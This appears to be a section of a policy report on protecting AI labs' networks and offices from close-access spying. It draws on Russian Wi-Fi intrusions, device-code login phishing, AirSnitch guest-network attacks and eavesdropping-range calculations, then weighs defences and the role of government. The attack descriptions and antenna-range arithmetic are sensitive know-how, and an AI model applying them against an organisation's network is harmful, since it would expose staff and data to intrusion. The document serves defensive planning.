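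For email and cloud services, Microsoft recommends passkeys, which work only on the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing that hackers can reuse. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, also recommends phishing-resistant logins against APT28. But the hackers who manipulated hotel Wi-Fi in 2026 found a method that didn't need a fake login page. From 16 July, some of their pages asked travellers to type a code into a real Microsoft page. The code belonged to a login that the hackers had started, so a traveller who entered it signed the hackers in. Microsoft advises companies to block this kind of login, which exists for devices without a proper keyboard, wherever they can.

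IMDA also tells companies to watch for "impossible travel", such as logins from Singapore and London within an hour. This check works poorly against close access, because a hacker across the street logs in from the same city as the company's staff.

### Keeping networks apart

A guest network should give visitors only internet access. In Washington, a single machine connected to both the guest Wi-Fi and the wired network let the hackers back in. A company can find such a connection only by testing from the guest side. Volexity also recommended separate environments for Wi-Fi and wired networks, so that a stolen Wi-Fi login doesn't give direct access to the servers.

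Separating guest and secure networks has become less reliable protection since researchers published the AirSnitch attacks in 2026. An attacker on a guest network can sometimes reach devices on the secure network if both use the same access points, according to SecureW2's *AirSnitch*. In one attack, "port stealing", the attacker's device claims the victim's hardware address, so the network equipment sends it the victim's traffic. In another, "gateway bouncing", the attacker sends traffic to the router, which forwards it to a device that the attacker can't contact directly.

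Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, considers some of these weaknesses difficult or impossible to fix within the existing Wi-Fi standards, including WPA3. SecureW2 recommends certificate-based login, encryption between the access points and the login server, and strict separation of the networks behind the access points, because each blocks a different part of the attack. SecureW2 sells certificate-based login, but Cisco also recommends protection at every layer. A lab could go further and give visitors their own access points and internet line, which costs little in a single office.

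Companies can also stop hackers from using company laptops to cross from one network to another. In its 2012 wireless guidelines, NIST advised organizations to decide which devices may use two networks at once and to enforce that decision. If the neighbour's laptop in Washington had switched off its Wi-Fi whenever it had a cable connection, the hackers would first have needed enough control of the laptop to switch the Wi-Fi back on.

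A lab can use cables instead of Wi-Fi in its most sensitive rooms. It then has to keep phones out too, since a phone can create its own wireless network or record a conversation. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the US rules for building secure intelligence rooms, cover both portable devices and wireless networks.

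Even moving one access point can help. Slashdot's *Russian Spies Jumped From One Network To Another Via Wi-Fi* excerpts a Wired report that Volexity traced the Washington intrusion to an access point in a conference room with outside windows, at the far end of the building. An access point deeper inside the building, or one with less transmit power, might not have reached the neighbour's laptop.

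### How far a Wi-Fi signal reaches

Engineers state radio power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. An access point might transmit at 20 dBm, which is 100 milliwatts. Every loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power. In open space, the loss in dB between a transmitter and a receiver is:

20 log₁₀(distance in metres) + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz) − 27.55

At 2,437 MHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, this comes to about 74 dB at 50 metres and 94 dB at 500 metres. Suppose the building's wall takes away another 15 dB, and the listener has a directional antenna with a gain of 15 dBi, which adds 15 dB. The listener then receives:

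- at 50 metres: 20 − 15 − 74 + 15 = −54 dBm
- at 500 metres: 20 − 15 − 94 + 15 = −74 dBm

The first signal is strong and the second is still usable. If the receiver needs at least −85 dBm, a reasonable assumption for slow Wi-Fi traffic, the formula gives these maximum ranges:

| Barrier | Ordinary antenna (0 dBi) | Directional antenna (15 dBi) |
|---|---|---|
| Wall only (15 dB) | 310 m | 1,740 m |
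| Wall and 40 dB of shielding | 3 m | 17 m |

A signal weakens by 20 dB when the distance increases tenfold, so an antenna with 15 dB of gain multiplies the listener's range by 10^(15/20), or about 5.6. Shielding of 40 dB divides the range by 10^(40/20), or 100. If a company moves its fence from 50 to 280 metres away, a listener can therefore cancel the benefit with one such antenna. To match 40 dB of shielding with distance alone, the company would have to move the fence five kilometres away.

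The formula assumes a clear path, a perfectly aimed antenna and no interference. In a city, other buildings usually shorten the range, though reflections can carry a signal around a corner. A wall's effect depends on its material, and a window may let through much more of the signal than concrete. At 5,500 MHz, which many newer networks use, the range falls by more than half. To join the network, the hacker must also transmit to the access point, but the directional antenna helps equally in that direction. A hacker who receives the signal may still be unable to decrypt it.

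The same arithmetic suggests why the conference room in Washington mattered. Across a 50-metre street, a laptop with no antenna gain would receive about −84 dBm through two 15 dB walls, barely enough for a connection. Through two plain 3 dB windows, it would receive about −60 dBm. The actual distance and materials are not public, so these figures only illustrate how much windows can affect signal strength.

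A data center on its own land can realistically maintain standoff distance, but an office rarely can. The OPCW, for example, had no control over who parked at the hotel next door.

### Shielded rooms

The best-known American standard for secure rooms is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive Number 705* (2010), or ICD 705. It applies to rooms that intelligence agencies have accredited for some of their most sensitive information. An AI lab that holds no such information doesn't have to follow it but can copy its methods.

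A room that follows ICD 705 isn't necessarily well shielded against radio. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that the ICD 705 specifications show a sheet of foil between two layers of drywall. The screws for the second layer make holes in the foil, and pipes and cables mostly pass through without special treatment. A stricter NSA specification requires shielding on all six sides, with special doors and filters, and can require 100 dB of attenuation at up to 10 GHz. In the example above, 100 dB would divide the Wi-Fi's range by 100,000, so nobody outside the room could receive it.

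According to the magazine, ICD 705 sets no required level of performance, but DAVIS Construction (2025), which builds such rooms, gives a minimum of 40 dB under the new guidelines. The magazine may be describing the rules before their 2025 revision. In any case, a lab that pays for shielding should have an independent company measure the finished room, because a badly fitted door can greatly weaken the shielding. Signals can also leave along power and data cables, so the Society of American Military Engineers lists filters alongside distance and shielding as protection against stray emissions.

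The timetable for these rooms has also become less clear. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required existing rooms to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). On 4 May 2026 the government withdrew the requirement for compliance plans, which many contractors had built around the 2028 deadline. Cushman & Wakefield, a property company, still expects the security requirements to become stricter.

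### Looking for transmitters and hidden devices

Radio sensors around a building can detect a rogue access point, but not equipment that only receives signals. With several sensors, security staff can estimate where the signal comes from and look for the car or bag containing the device. The sensors may raise false alarms on a busy street, where every passing phone can create a network, so staff need time to investigate.

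A sweep is a search for surveillance devices already planted indoors. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDI 5240.05* (2006) gives sweeps two purposes: ensuring that sensitive workplaces contain no such devices, and identifying hazards that would make surveillance easier. The second may be more useful in an ordinary office. A sweep team that finds a live network socket in the lobby can have it switched off before anyone plugs something in. But a sweep can't detect a device that a visitor leaves the next day, and a device that stores recordings without transmitting them is harder to find.

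### Hotels, cafés and homes

Travellers can avoid much of the risk by not using the hotel's network. Microsoft recommends mobile data where practical, or a company-managed travel router that sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the company. An IMSI catcher could still interfere with the mobile connection, but it couldn't read traffic inside the tunnel.

The hotel campaign also shows why staff shouldn't install anything a Wi-Fi login page offers, since the hackers disguised malware as browser or system updates. One program, ChocoShell, stole saved passwords, Wi-Fi credentials and login tokens, the small files that keep a user signed in. A stolen token can let hackers into an account without a password or second factor, so even good login rules may not help once a traveller has installed the program. Microsoft and the security company ReliaQuest disagree about which group was responsible,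 The Record reports, but the same precautions apply.

Microsoft advises companies to limit what employees disclose to hotels about their identity, employer and travel plans, and to consider whether a company event needs the venue's Wi-Fi. A lab holding a research retreat could bring its own internet connection.

The simplest rule in public places is to keep sensitive work off the screen. A privacy filter blocks the view from the side but not from directly behind, and people nearby can still overhear conversations. Since December 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has advised highly targeted people to use end-to-end encrypted messaging and phishing-resistant logins on their phones. A company can give employees a number to call if someone follows them or asks odd questions at the door. It can remove their details from its website, but it can't make their home addresses secret.

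### Neighbours and counter-intelligence

After the Washington case, a company might ask neighbouring organizations to require a second factor for remote logins, share an emergency contact and agree in advance to preserve their records after an intrusion. Neighbours have little obligation to agree, and a small office may not have anyone to do the work. A landlord could organize this more easily because it already deals with every tenant. But if the company's own Wi-Fi refuses unknown devices, its neighbours' password security matters little.

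Staff at hotels, cafés and car parks can spot and report things that login records don't show, such as an unattended laptop or a car that stays in the same odd position for hours. They would need to know whom to call and to accept that most of what they report will turn out to be harmless.

A counter-intelligence service can connect an odd event at one company with information from elsewhere. In Britain, the NPSA, which advises on physical and personnel security, and the NCSC, which advises on computer security, publish joint advice for technology companies. American companies can contact the FBI. Companies should arrange the contact before anything happens, so that an employee who notices an unfamiliar antenna doesn't have to persuade a stranger to take the report seriously.

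### The measures against the four cases

"Prevented" in this table means the measure would have blocked the access method the hackers used or were preparing to use. The measures are the targeted organization's, not the hotel's or café's. The Palo Alto entries assume the prosecutors' allegations are true.

| Measure | Lausanne, 2016 | The Hague, 2018 | Washington, 2022 | Palo Alto, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
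| Certificate-based login | No effect: the hackers worked from the official's own laptop, which would have held the key. | Probably prevented: the team would have had no Wi-Fi password to intercept. | Prevented: guessed passwords would not have opened the Wi-Fi. | Partly prevented: it would have protected the office Wi-Fi but not staff in cafés. |
| Device checks | Possibly detected: a check might have found the malware. | Probably prevented: the team's computer would have failed the check. | Prevented: the neighbour's laptop would have failed the check. | Partly prevented: the recruit's laptop could not have joined the company's network. |
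| No Wi-Fi in sensitive rooms | No effect: the official was in a hotel. | Partly prevented: those rooms would have had no Wi-Fi to attack, but others would. | Possibly prevented: the hackers used an access point in a conference room. | No effect: the recruit worked outside the office. |
| Separate guest network | No effect: the attack began on the hotel's network. | No effect: the team wanted staff logins. | Partly prevented: it would have blocked the hackers' return but not their first entry. | No effect: nothing suggests that the handlers used the guest Wi-Fi. |
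| Detection of rogue transmitters | No effect: the employer's sensors would have been in Canada. | Possibly detected: sensors could have noticed an imitation network once the team transmitted. | No effect: the hackers joined the real network. | Possibly detected: sensors could have noticed an imitation network near the office. |
| Shielding | No effect: it doesn't protect a hotel guest. | Prevented, if every room with Wi-Fi had it: the antenna would have received almost nothing. | Prevented, if every room with Wi-Fi had it: the signal would not have crossed the street. | No effect: the laptops were in cafés. |
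| Standoff distance | No effect: an officer stayed in the same hotel. | Possibly prevented: distance weakens the signal, but the antenna makes up for much of the loss. | Probably prevented: an ordinary laptop far away would have received too little. | No effect: the employees walked out to the cafés. |
| Sweeps for planted devices | No effect: the hackers used software on the official's laptop. | No effect: the equipment was in a car outside the property. | No effect: the hackers used a neighbour's ordinary laptop. | No effect: the recruit kept his equipment in public places. |
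| Rules for travel and public places | Prevented: mobile data would have kept the laptop off the hotel Wi-Fi. | No effect: the team targeted the OPCW's own building. | No effect: the hackers attacked the office. | Partly prevented: he would have had no screens to photograph but could still have followed people. |
| Agreements with neighbours | No effect: the hotel was far from the employer's office. | Possibly detected: hotel staff could have reported the car, though it looked ordinary. | Possibly prevented: the neighbour could have required a second factor. | Possibly detected: café staff could have reported an unattended laptop. |
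| Contact with counter-intelligence | No known effect: no service is known to have noticed the officers. | Prevented: the MIVD stopped the team. | No known effect: a security company found the intruder. | Detected: a 911 call and company footage led investigators to the recruit. |

The Hague column is the least certain, because the team's undisclosed technique might have defeated certificates and device checks. Shielding would still have worked, since it blocks the signal regardless of the technique used.

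In Lausanne, the travel rule would have worked only if the official had followed it for the whole conference. Mobile data abroad was expensive in 2016, and a person with work to finish might well have joined the free Wi-Fi. A company can reduce the temptation by paying for the data and setting its laptops to refuse open networks.

Sweeps would have had no effect in any of the four cases, since none is known to involve a device planted inside the target's building. But this reflects which cases are public. A sweep could find a listening device like the one alleged to have been in an OpenAI conference room.

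Together, certificates, device checks and a strict travel rule would have blocked the known way into the victims' systems in Lausanne and Washington, and probably in The Hague. None requires construction. In Palo Alto, they would not have stopped the home visits or the car chase, which a company can't prevent with computer settings.

### What a company can't do alone

A company has little authority over the street outside. Its guards can ask a driver what he is doing but generally can't search the car or make him leave a public parking space. In Palo Alto, the company's cameras had filmed the recruit's car before the chase, but parking there was not a crime, and the footage became useful only after the employee called 911.

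Federal law also bars American companies from jamming a suspicious transmitter. A jammer could block a neighbour's emergency call. The ban can also cover monitoring software that sends false disconnect messages to force devices off a rogue network. In 2014 Marriott agreed to pay the US communications regulator $600,000 because staff at a Nashville hotel had used such a feature against guests' personal hotspots. A lab that detects a rogue access point can set its own laptops to avoid it, look for its source and call the police.

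Privacy law also limits monitoring. In the United States, sensors that record only network names and signal strengths raise few legal problems, but recording what strangers send could expose a lab to a wiretapping lawsuit. In 2013 a federal appeals court whose rulings apply in California allowed such a suit against Google for collecting data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi. In Europe, even a phone's hardware address can count as personal data, so a lab there may need to justify how long it keeps its sensor records.

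Shielding is difficult to install in leased buildings. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) advises tenants to check whether they need the landlord's consent for alterations, and notes that the work can't be done while people occupy the space. Many existing secure rooms would need a complete rebuild to meet the 2025 rules, though rebuilding may cost less than upgrading. Accreditation typically takes another 12 to 18 months. A lab that only copies the standard can skip accreditation, but it still needs the landlord's permission and somewhere for its staff to work during construction.

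Secure rooms cost about $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development, a magazine about business locations. A 10,000-square-foot floor would therefore cost $3.5 million to $10 million. A leading AI developer could easily afford that, but a start-up or university group might not be able to.

The greater drawback for a leading lab is probably slower research. People in a shielded room can't check a message on their phone, bring in a personal laptop or join a video call from their usual device. Researchers who share code all day may start to work around the rules, for instance by discussing results in the corridor. A small room for the few tasks that involve weights is easier to defend than a whole office where staff resent the restrictions.

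### Whether companies need government protection

The case for leaving protection to companies is strongest when the attack methods are known. A government can't choose how a lab's staff log in to its Wi-Fi or stop an engineer from opening a laptop in a café. The Washington target could have prevented the intrusion with a commercial product that required no security clearance or secret briefing. Companies can also move faster than a government programme, which would have to write rules, vet people and inspect buildings. The vetting could exclude many foreign researchers, and a lab with offices in several countries would have to satisfy several governments.

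The case for government protection is that agencies can see and do things companies can't. An intelligence service, with help from foreign partners, stopped the only team of GRU hackers caught in the act. No company could lawfully have followed the men from the airport or sent them home. Agencies also know about techniques they keep secret, so a company that defends itself only against publicly known methods may prepare for the wrong attack. In 2024 RAND expected AI labs to need help from national security agencies to reach RAND's highest security level.

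But the OPCW is an unusual example, because its host country had a duty to protect it and the MIVD was already watching for foreign spies. A private lab can't count on the same attention. Miller reports that after the Palo Alto arrest, US Attorney Craig Missakian promised to prosecute foreign efforts to turn Silicon Valley into "a base for foreign intelligence operations". Prosecution may deter some recruits, but it does little to deter handlers who stay in Russia. It also comes after an employee has had a frightening drive.

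Defence contractors own their secure rooms, while the government sets the rules for the rooms and approves them, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence. The Security Industry Association counts more than ten thousand secure areas in the private sector. AI labs could use the same arrangement for their most sensitive work without putting every researcher under government rules.

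The known cases support making companies responsible for securing logins, laptops and travel now, because these measures work without government help. They also support involving governments in tracking foreign officers and warning likely targets, which companies can't do themselves. It is harder to say who should pay for shielding and other protection against techniques that only intelligence agencies know about. A company can't judge whether the expense is worthwhile unless an agency tells it something about the threat, and the agency may refuse because a warning could reveal how it got the information.
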